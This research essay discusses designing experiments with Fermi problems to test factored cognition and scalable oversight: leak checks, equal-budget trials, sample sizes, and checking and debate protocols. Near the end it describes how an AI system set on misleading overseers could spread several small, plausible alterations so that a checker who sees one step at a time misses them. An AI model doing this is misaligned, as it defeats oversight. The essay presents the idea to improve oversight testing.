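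Blocking pages can also make models perform worse than they would without search. LiveBrowseComp gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models scored 6.2 per cent on average, compared with 26.1 per cent without a search tool. An experiment that blocks the root answer should therefore include a group without search, to show whether the restricted search helps or misleads the workers.

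### Checking for leaks

The simplest check is to ask workers for direct guesses, without search, before the experiment starts. If most workers are almost exactly right, the question is too well known to show whether splitting helps. Researchers should also compare the direct guesses with the split answers, because someone who knows the root answer can choose leaves that multiply to give it, perhaps without meaning to. For example, if the product of two independent leaves should have a spread of about 0.42 orders of magnitude, a spread of 0.05 would suggest that workers fitted the leaves to an answer they already had.

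An oddly specific answer can also reveal a leak, because someone estimating a school's water use is unlikely to get exactly 65,016 litres. Wrong answer keys are even more useful for detecting leaks, because a good estimator should not match them. A model that repeatedly gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania may well have had access to the Science Olympiad key, although it could have made the same mistake independently.

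A researcher can also change a quantity in the question and see whether the answer changes by the right amount. If the question asks about a 40-week school year instead of one week, the estimate should rise by a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. A model that still answers about 65,000 litres is probably repeating something it remembers. The change should be large enough that ordinary variation between attempts cannot hide its effect. A model that remembers the whole worked solution could still pass by changing one number in it.

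The page with the plumber question reports a related test in which a version of T5 chose among three possible answers. It was right 38.9 per cent of the time when it saw the correct supporting numbers and 40.9 per cent when the numbers were wrong. Guessing would have given 33 per cent. The model was therefore not calculating the answer from those numbers.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can show whether a question set as a whole has leaked. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately trained models on a set's questions. The models improved notably on those questions, and their gain on newly written extensions of them was markedly different. Search agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp's new questions than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for both sets.

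For Fermi problems, the new questions should match the old ones in how widely direct guesses vary and in the score that a constant answer gets. There also need to be enough new questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.35, a difference in average score of less than about 0.13 between RealFP's test questions and Sentinel's 29 new ones could easily be due to chance. With 200 new questions, a difference of 0.06 would suggest a leak.

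## What a success shows when the problem is easy to split

Suppose a researcher writes 200 new Fermi problems whose answers nobody can look up, gives the parts to workers who cannot see the whole, and gets accurate estimates back. A sceptic could still dismiss the result, for three reasons:

1. Most Fermi problems split into a short product, and the split is easy to see.
2. One worker could have done the whole problem in a few minutes.
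3. The only hard part left is knowing facts, such as how much water a student uses in a day.

If all three are true, the experiment mainly tested whether workers know everyday quantities. It would be weak evidence about tasks that no single worker can grasp, such as judging a 200-page safety assessment.

The first reason is mostly right about RealFP, where a typical solution has two sub-questions. But a short split is not always obvious. The average RealFP question contains 3.7 nouns, and Kalyan and colleagues found that the facts and sub-questions add about four more. For example, the question about a school's water does not mention students.

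The second reason holds for nearly every Fermi problem. But because one worker can do the whole problem, a researcher can measure how much accuracy is lost by dividing it, which is impossible when a task is too big for one person.

The third reason is a guess about where the errors come from, and an experiment can test it.

### The sub-questions Ought gave to oracles

Ought ran into a similar problem in 2018, when it held seven one-hour online sessions to test factored cognition. Each had 7 to 10 participants, who split questions into sub-questions and answered them in separate workspaces, usually with 90 seconds for each. All but one session used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

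One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, so the sceptic's second reason applies to reading comprehension too. Ought estimated that the same questions took at least one to two hours when participants divided them, and the participants finished only a few.

Ought would have learned little from spending time on sub-questions that splitting could clearly answer, so it added "oracles" to its software. An oracle is a participant with unlimited time and all the background information who answers those sub-questions directly and leaves the more interesting ones to everyone else.

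The same rule would remove much of a Fermi problem. In the school-water question, an oracle could supply the number of days in a week and the number of students, and do the multiplication. The other workers would still have to choose the factors and decide whether a student's water includes showers at home. In the question about emptying Mount Everest, they would also have to decide where the mountain starts. A researcher could keep only the questions on which workers still make mistakes after an oracle has supplied the facts and the arithmetic.

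### Four replies to the objection

One reply is that models do fail at choosing the factors. Small language models did worse when they had to list factors for a program to multiply, and Kalyan and colleagues found that T5 seldom produced meaningful splits when given only the question. In 2019, Ought fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split estimation questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. On questions held back from training, its steps matched a person's only 15 per cent of the time.

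That figure understates how good the splits were, since a different split can work just as well. The bigger weakness of this reply is that its evidence comes from small or old models. The frontier model that Sentinel tested scored about the same on questions with short and long solutions, so it may seldom choose bad factors. A researcher would need to check how often the workers in the experiment choose bad factors.

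Another reply is that some questions require an unusual simplification, such as treating a mountain as a cone. Kalyan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of RealFP questions involve simplifications like this or unusual attributes of objects. One example is how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted. The solver has to realise that floating ice can be ignored, because it already displaces its own weight of water, and that most of the ice on land is in Antarctica.

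However, the score may not show whether a worker knew to leave out floating ice. Antarctica's ice covers about 14 million square kilometres and is about 2 kilometres thick. It would raise the sea by roughly 70 metres if spread over the ocean's 360 million square kilometres. Sea ice is only a metre or two thick, so a worker who wrongly included it would add only about 10 centimetres to the estimate. A researcher would have to read the tree or ask about floating ice separately to test for the insight. Even then, one person can hold the whole solution in mind, so these questions address the sceptic's first reason but not the second.

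A third reply is that failing an easy test can be informative even if passing it is not. Suppose a method that works on hard tasks has a 95 per cent chance of passing an easy test, and one that does not has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the probability that the method works on hard tasks at 54 per cent after a pass and 20 per cent after a fail.

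This holds only if the splitting caused the failure. In Ought's Relay project, also in 2018, programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle and passed their notes and code to the next person. They solved only four of 40 puzzles. Goldhaber and Evans write in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that each puzzle would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone, but they did not rigorously compare the two ways of working. Ought also noted that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone. A one-line bug probably contributed to the failure of the longest chain, which had 41 players. Goldhaber could not tell whether the poor results came from the puzzles, the teams, the software or something else.

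A Fermi experiment could end the same way. If isolated workers do badly, the researcher needs to know whether one worker with the same amount of time would have done better.

The last reply is that researchers can find faults in a procedure with little work by testing it on easy problems. Ought's seven sessions in 2018 used about 50 hours of participants' time. If a leaf takes two minutes, 50 hours would produce 1,500 leaf answers, enough for 500 trees with three leaves each. Harder tasks can take far more work. One of Ought's trees in 2019 ran for over two months, with 22 participants and 195 pieces of work, and still had no answer at the top.

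Fermi problems would reveal some faults but not others. Ought learned that software should assign the work, because people found this difficult to do by hand, and a Fermi experiment would probably have shown the same. Ought also concluded that limiting how much workers read and write, for example to 400 characters, might be better than limiting them to 90 seconds. Fermi problems are a poor test of a text limit because answers such as "18 litres per student" are far shorter than 400 characters. They could also lead to procedures that are too specialised. Many strategies that participants tried in 2019 suited only the rules of Ought's game and the music reviews it used, and a procedure developed entirely on Fermi problems might work only for multiplication.

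I think the last two replies justify using Fermi problems early in a research project, but they do not justify much confidence in a method that passes tests on them.

### A trial with equal budgets

A better trial would compare three ways of answering the same questions:

| Method | Worker time per question | Who sees the root question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct guess | 30 seconds | The one worker |
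| One worker with the whole budget | 12 minutes | The one worker |
| Isolated workers | 12 minutes in total | Only the worker who writes the tree |

In the isolated method, one person could spend four minutes writing the tree, and up to four others could each spend two minutes estimating one leaf. A computer would do the arithmetic, so nobody could adjust the result towards a direct guess. Direct guesses at the questions should vary widely, and nobody should be able to look up the root answer.

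Budgets need to be equal because the effect of extra labour can be mistaken for a benefit of splitting. In the third Buenos Aires study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues gave both groups and individuals up to five minutes per question, so a group of four had up to 20 minutes of worker time. The groups improved more than the individuals, but some of that difference could have come from the additional 15 minutes.

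The difference between the single worker and the direct guess would show the combined benefit of more time and being able to split the question, while comparing the single worker with the isolated workers would show how much isolation hurts performance. On short questions, the single worker may well do better than the isolated workers, because a single worker can use the whole problem to interpret the parts and doesn't have to explain anything to others.

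The result can be encouraging even if the isolated workers do worse than the single worker. For hard tasks, it matters more whether their disadvantage grows with the size of the problem. To test this, the researcher could write questions with two, four and eight leaves, and give the longer ones more workers and a bigger budget. Suppose the isolated workers' error is 0.1 orders of magnitude higher than the single worker's on questions with two leaves. If the gap is still 0.1 with eight leaves, isolation may be acceptable on longer tasks. If it has grown to 0.6, the method will probably fail on something the size of a safety assessment. Either conclusion would involve a lot of extrapolation.

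A variant could make the problem too big for one worker. The researcher could spread the facts about a school's water use across several long documents and let each worker read only one. Ought did something similar in 2019, when it limited each judge to 650 characters of a music review. The trial would need two kinds of single worker for comparison. One would have the same reading limit, to show what a person can do without splitting the problem. The other could read everything, to show how much accuracy the isolated workers still lack. If the isolated workers did much better than the first kind and nearly as well as the second, the sceptic's second reason would no longer apply, at least for information that divides neatly into documents.

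### Finding where the error comes from

To test whether only the facts are hard, the researcher can vary who writes the tree and who supplies the leaf values. This gives four combinations. In the table, the numbers are invented average errors in orders of magnitude, ignoring whether an estimate is too high or too low:

| | Reference values in the leaves | Workers' values in the leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
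| Expert's tree | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Workers' tree | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When workers do everything, the average error is 0.9. Giving them reference values lowers it only to 0.7, while giving them the expert's tree lowers it to 0.5. In this example, most of the error comes from choosing the wrong factors, so better reference values would not help much.

If the sceptic is right that only the facts are hard, workers' trees with reference values should instead be almost as accurate as the expert's, with errors of perhaps 0.15 and 0.1 respectively. Nearly all the remaining error would disappear once workers could look up the facts.

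The two improvements need not add up to the total. Changing both the tree and the values takes the error from 0.9 to 0.1, an improvement of 0.8, but changing only the tree gains 0.4 and changing only the values gains 0.2. This is normal when independent errors combine, because the larger one hides much of the smaller one. Errors can also cancel, so that if a worker leaves out a factor of two and doubles another factor, correcting either mistake alone makes the answer worse. Researchers should therefore report all four averages instead of dividing the error into percentages.

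RealFP would not work well for this trial as it stands. Its solutions always produce the answer in the key, so the expert's tree with reference values would have zero error even if the tree and the values were both wrong. The trial needs root answers that someone has measured independently, such as a count of marbles or a reading from a water meter.

Workers' trees also need their own reference values. If a worker estimates a school's water use from the number of taps, somebody has to find out how many taps the school has. That person should not know the root answer, or they might choose values that lead to it. If no reliable value exists, the researcher should record that the leaf cannot be checked, instead of using another estimate as the reference value.

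The 2021 experiment with T5 came close to this comparison, but it could not separate the two sources of error because the facts T5 received from the worked solution also revealed most of the tree.

### How many questions the trial needs

The unit of analysis should be the question, because the number of workers is a misleading measure of a trial's size. If a hundred people answer one question about a bucket, its ambiguity and any error in its answer key affect all hundred scores. The result may be very precise for that question and still provide little evidence about splitting in general.

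For each question, the researcher calculates the average size of the log error under two methods and subtracts one from the other. The spread of these paired differences, meaning their standard deviation, determines how many questions the trial needs:

number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × spread / gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of the stated size. The two values sum to 2.8, so with a spread of 1 order of magnitude and a gain of 0.2, the required sample size is (2.8 / 0.2)², or 196.

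| Gain to detect, in orders of magnitude | Questions if the spread is 1 | Questions if the spread is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 126 |

Both spreads are realistic for small language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič's confidence intervals imply a spread of about 1 when they compared teams with and without solution templates, and about 2 when they had models list factors. People's spread might differ, so a pilot with 30 or 40 questions would be worthwhile.

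RealFP's test set has only 49 questions with five or more steps. With a spread of 1 order of magnitude, a trial using all of them could reliably detect only gains of about 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) or more. Anyone who wants to study longer trees will have to write more questions.

Adding workers to each question can help, but not as much as adding questions. Suppose the true benefit of splitting varies between questions with a spread of 0.6, and differences between individual workers add noise with a spread of 0.8. The combined spread is 1, so the trial needs 196 questions with one attempt by each method. With four attempts by each method, the spread of the worker noise falls by half and the trial needs only 102 questions, but it uses 408 attempts per method instead of 196. This is worth doing only if good questions are harder to get than workers.

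The three-method trial would take about 80 hours of worker time for 196 questions, which is more than Ought's seven sessions but still feasible. Each person should work on a given question under only one method, but use all three methods across different questions, so that a few skilled people don't improve the results of just one method. The 196 questions are enough for only one comparison, so the researcher should decide beforehand which matters most, probably the isolated workers against the single worker.

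### Finding an altered factor

Overseers usually have to check an answer that an AI system has already produced. Partly for this reason, Ought switched in 2019 from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. It also switched because checking is often easier than producing, and because producing anything interesting required extremely large trees.

Fermi problems suit a simple test of checking:

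1. Collect worked solutions and have someone verify every factor.
2. In half of the solutions, multiply or divide one factor by 3, 10 or 30. Recalculate the later steps so that the arithmetic is still correct.
3. Show each checker one step, with enough context to understand it, and ask how likely it is that someone has altered it.
4. Compare the checkers' answers with the record of what was altered.

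For example, one checker might see the claim that a student uses 180 litres of water a day at school, when the original solution had 18. The researcher knows exactly where the mistake is and how big, even if nobody knows how much water the school uses. The test therefore depends less on the answer key than an ordinary Fermi experiment does.

The closest precedent, Ought (2020), used film reviews instead of numbers. Experts made claims about reviews by the critic Roger Ebert and supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claims. Judges saw one step of an argument without the others and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If any step seemed invalid, the whole argument failed.

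Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell true from false. When judges saw the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it classified about 69 per cent of the claims correctly. But the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, and two other settings that looked reasonable gave 59 and 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about individual steps.

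A Fermi test can reproduce the judges' most common mistake in that experiment, which was failing to notice that important evidence was missing. Under one setting, they made this mistake in eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed. The equivalent in a Fermi problem is a missing factor. If someone removes the number of days from the school-water solution, the answer is seven times too low, but every remaining leaf is correct, so only a checker who sees how the parts combine could notice the error. The trial should include missing factors and report them separately from altered ones.

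False alarms also accumulate. If checkers wrongly reject 10 per cent of good steps, and one rejection is enough to fail a solution, a correct solution will fail 34 per cent of the time if it has four steps and 65 per cent of the time if it has ten. Having several people check each step would help, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

A harder version would let someone choose the alterations to avoid detection. Changing one factor from 18 to 180 is fairly conspicuous. Multiplying three factors by 2.15 each also makes the answer about ten times too high, but each altered factor could pass as a reasonable estimate, so a checker who sees only one step has almost no chance of noticing. An overseer would face something closer to this if an AI system were trying to mislead them, so a method that catches only single large errors would not be reassuring.

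For comparison, some other checkers should see the whole solution, and others only the question and final answer. The latter could check the answer by splitting the problem themselves, as participants learned to do in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

### Adding a debate

Researchers could also have two AI models argue for different estimates and ask a judge to choose between them. Such debates are a common proposal for scalable oversight, but no one seems to have published an experiment that uses them on Fermi problems. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, the models debated without a judge and revised their own answers.

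The closest experiment used school arithmetic. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes debates about 100 word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with plausible wrong answers that the researchers generated. The debaters were stronger models than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some of them had a calculator. These problems have exact answers and include the numbers needed to calculate them, so a judge can in principle redo the calculation. In a Fermi debate, the judge would also have to decide which assumptions are more believable.

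The two estimates would need to be far enough apart that only one is defensible. A debate over whether the answer is 5,600 or 19,000 jelly beans would mostly be about the size of a jelly bean. If the correct answer comes from a measurement and the other is wrong by a factor of 30, the judge has a fair question to decide.

The trial would also need simpler forms of judging for comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one side, and with showing the judge only an answer. These comparisons matter especially for Fermi problems, because common sense is sometimes enough for the judge to choose correctly, for example between 5 million and a billion new cars a year.
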